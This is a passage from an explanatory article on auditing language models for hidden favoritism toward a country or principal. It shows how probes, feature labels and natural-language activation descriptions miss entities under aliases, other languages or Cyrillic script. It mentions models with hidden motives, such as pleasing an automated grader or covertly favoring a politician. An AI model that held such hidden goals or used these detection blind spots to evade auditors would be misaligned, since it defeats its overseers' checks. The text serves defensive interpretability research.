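The last name is the formal name of Mexico. A probe that used only the first number, with a threshold of 0.5, would get all four right. So the model has the information in this example, and the inspector misses it because the country and its spelling always appeared together in the probe's training examples. Adding "美国" as a positive example and "United Mexican States" as a negative one would make the probe rely more on the first number. If other countries' Chinese names had totals near 0.1, a lower threshold for Chinese text would also work.

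Mexico's formal name in Spanish, "Estados Unidos Mexicanos", causes a different problem because it begins with "Estados Unidos", the usual Spanish name for the United States. The model's state at "Unidos" can't yet reflect "Mexicanos", so a probe that reports the United States at that point may be working correctly. Running the probe only at the end of the full name would avoid this false positive, but running it on every token of a document will produce it.

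The closest evidence on transfer between names comes from Gopal and colleagues. Their probe, which predicted whether two names belong to the same person, transferred well from Latin to Devanagari names overall, but poorly to pairs with little spelling in common. A probe can detect information that a model's answers don't reflect, so establishing favoritism requires testing the model's decisions, even if the probe handles every name.

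### Feature labels that fail in another script

An autoencoder can produce more features than anyone can inspect by hand, so researchers often have a language model label them. The labeling model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "political leaders". Someone looking for a politician's features may then search only the labels, without reading the texts.

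*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tested whether features with such labels respond to the same content in both Serbian scripts, Latin and Cyrillic. The procedure was:

1. Take 300 sentences from news, children's articles and travel guides, each in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts.
2. Run them through Gemma-3-27B, a 62-layer model from Google, and record which features are active at the end of each sentence.
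3. Select features that are active for both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose labels describe content instead of language or form.
4. Count how often these features are inactive when the same content appears in another form.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which a selected feature was inactive:

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
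|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the features missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin letters. The two versions differ only in script, so meaning can't explain the gap. At layer 16, the two miss rates were nearly equal.

One feature labeled "political leaders" was active for a sentence about a leader named Hu in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but inactive for the Serbian Cyrillic version. Some features had the opposite problem, such as one labeled "diseases and conditions" that was active for a sentence in Cyrillic but not for the same sentence in Latin letters.

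The study suggests that features work best on the forms of text a model has seen most. English accounts for about 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%. A 2016 estimate puts Serbian usage at roughly 70% Latin script and 30% Cyrillic. Miss rates rise as the form of text gets rarer, but without the model's actual training data, the study couldn't test the explanation directly.

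The real gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than in these figures. The study chose features because they responded to the English and Russian versions, which gives those languages an advantage. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because the study used neither script to choose features.

Some misses may also have little to do with the label. The study selected features whose labels described content, but apparently didn't check that the content was in the sentence. A feature for "political leaders" might have been active at the end of a sentence for an unrelated reason. The study also read features only at the last token, so the feature could have responded to "Hu" earlier in the Cyrillic sentence. The miss rate could be lower or higher for an inspector who reads features at names.

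Most features stayed active when the script changed. The active features for the same sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.73, measured as Lindsey and colleagues did. If both versions activated equally many features, about 84% of each set was shared. An inspector who combines many features may therefore miss little, but relying on a single "United States" feature could mean missing every mention in a particular script.

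Labels can also cause false alarms. In Yona and colleagues' study, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a neuron. Someone who labeled it "Madrid" after looking at a few travel articles would mistake football reports for text about the city.

### Descriptions that name the wrong entity

A newer method turns hidden states into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models to do this:

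1. The first model receives a hidden state and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The second model receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the state.
3. Training adjusts both models to bring the reconstruction closer to the original.

For an original state *h*, a reconstruction *ĥ* and the average state *h̄*, the measure of success is

score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

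A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always using the average state. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Even at 0.8, the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variation between states, which may include what distinguishes one country from a similar one.

This method doesn't require choosing an entity in advance. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began. That led the researchers to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

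But the training doesn't directly reward true statements. If a text is about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about specific details. This is a serious weakness for someone following a particular politician, because a description can get the country and the topic right but name the wrong person.

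Aliases also make it harder to measure such errors. For one text about Korean historical records, the researchers counted a description's reference to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" as false because the text didn't mention that source. But this is the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, which another sample text in the paper mentions by its English title. If the tested text also used the English title, the description identified the right work by its Korean one.

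The reverse problem can occur when an inspector searches the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted references to languages by matching words. A similar search for "the United States" would need a list of aliases too, because otherwise it would miss descriptions that mention "America" or "officials in Washington", even if the method had correctly identified the country.

The language of the description seems to matter less. When the researchers translated descriptions into French, the second model's reconstructions became only slightly worse. But this result is an average over whole descriptions, and losing a single name might barely affect it.

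The choice of layer can also hide an entity. In an audit of a model with a hidden motive to please an automated grader, descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned the motive, but those from two thirds of the way through didn't. Morand and colleagues also got different results when they decoded "The City of Lights" at different layers.

The other choice is which tokens to describe. The method is slow, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In one test they sampled 50 tokens per transcript. If a name takes up 5 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including any of them. An inspector tracing a known entity should start with the tokens that mention it, then sample other places where the model may represent it without naming it.

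A claim in a description is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim also usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this check is too noisy to settle whether any single claim is true.

### How an average hides the weak names

Any of these tools can look good overall while performing badly on particular names. Suppose that an inspector tests a detector for the United States and gets these results, which are invented:

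| Name | Share of mentions | Detected | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the United States | 50% | 95% | 47.5 points |
| America | 30% | 80% | 24 points |
| Washington, meaning the government | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
| 美国 | 10% | 60% | 6 points |
| All mentions | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5 points |

The detector catches 82.5% of mentions overall but misses half of those that use "Washington". Together, "Washington" and "美国" account for a fifth of the mentions but just over half of the misses. If the model favors the country only in Chinese conversations, the relevant detection rate is 60%.

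The overall percentage of mentions found would also depend on how often each name appears in the documents. In a mostly Chinese collection, where 90% of the mentions were "美国" and 10% were "the United States", the same detector would find 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 95 = 63.5% of them.

Rare names need to be sampled separately, because a random sample of 100 mentions from the original documents would contain only about 10 uses of "Washington" for the government. If the detector found 5 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 24% to 76%. If it found 50 of 100 such uses, the interval would narrow to about 40% to 60%.

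Detection rates also need to be compared with false alarm rates. If the detector responded to 50% of the references to the government in Washington and 40% of those to the city, it would barely distinguish the two. Lowering the threshold might raise the first figure to 90%, but this would be no improvement if the second rose to 85%.

### A procedure for checking every name

These problems suggest a procedure that works for all three tools:

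1. **List the names by type and language.** Include official names, short forms, abbreviations, nicknames, metonyms and descriptions. Mark the intended meaning of ambiguous names. Someone who knows the language should check that the names correspond, to avoid mismatches like those in Gopal and colleagues' first test set.
2. **Hold out whole names and languages.** Train a probe on "the United States" and "America", for example, and test it on "USA". In another test, leave out all Chinese text. The held-out examples should play no part in choosing a feature, a layer or a threshold either.
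3. **Add look-alikes.** For the United States, these could include Canada, the formal name of Mexico, Washington as a city, and passages about American topics that don't refer to the country.
4. **Report results for each name.** Give the detection rate, the false-alarm rate on the look-alikes, and the number of examples behind each.
5. **Confirm by intervention.** Change the representation that the tool found and see whether the model's decisions change under every name.

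Holding out only sentences leaves the same names in training and testing, as in Sakata and colleagues' probe. Holding out a language also tests something different from holding out a name. A probe might transfer from English "America" to Spanish "América" because the spellings are similar, but fail on Chinese "美国". The Spanish sentences also need to make clear that "América" means the country, not the continents.

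Look-alikes are useful for testing the model's decisions as well as the detector. One version of Lamerton and Roger's model favored both its principal and similar politicians. Comparing the principal only with very different politicians could have made a preference for a group look like loyalty to one person.

In a test of decisions, the controls should also have names of the same kind and in the same language. For each name,

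extra favor = score for the principal − average score for the controls

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model rates how reasonable each side's demands are in otherwise identical trade disputes. In English, it gives "the United States" 7 out of 10 and "Canada" 5. In Chinese, it gives "美国" 6 and "加拿大", the Chinese name for Canada, 4. The model favors the United States by 2 points in both languages. Comparing "美国" with the English "Canada" would understate that preference as 1 point, because the model's ratings are 1 point lower in Chinese.

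Suppose the inspector then suppresses a feature labeled "United States". The country's English rating falls from 7 to 5, while Canada's stays at 5. In Chinese, neither rating changes. The feature contributes to the preference in English, but the preference in Chinese depends on something else. An inspector who repeated only the English test would wrongly conclude that suppressing the feature had removed the favoritism. If Canada's English rating had also fallen, from 5 to 3, the gap would still be 2 points, and the intervention would only have lowered the model's ratings in general.

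Researchers can also intervene by editing a written description of a model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's state partway through a poem, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and made related changes. They converted both versions back into states and added the difference to the model's own state, which changed the planned rhyme about half the time. A researcher could likewise replace "the United States" with "Canada", then repeat the test starting from a mention of "美国". A failure would be weak evidence against a shared representation, since the method often fails even when the description seems right.

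The procedure takes many more conversations when the inspector doesn't know the principal. With 30 candidates, eight names for each in each of five languages, and 20 conversations per name, a full test would take 24,000 conversations. The inspector could reduce this to 6,000 by starting with two names per candidate in each language, the most common one and an alias with a very different spelling. The inspector could then test the remaining names for any candidate that stood out. This shortcut can miss a preference that appears only under an untested nickname, so the results should list the untested names.
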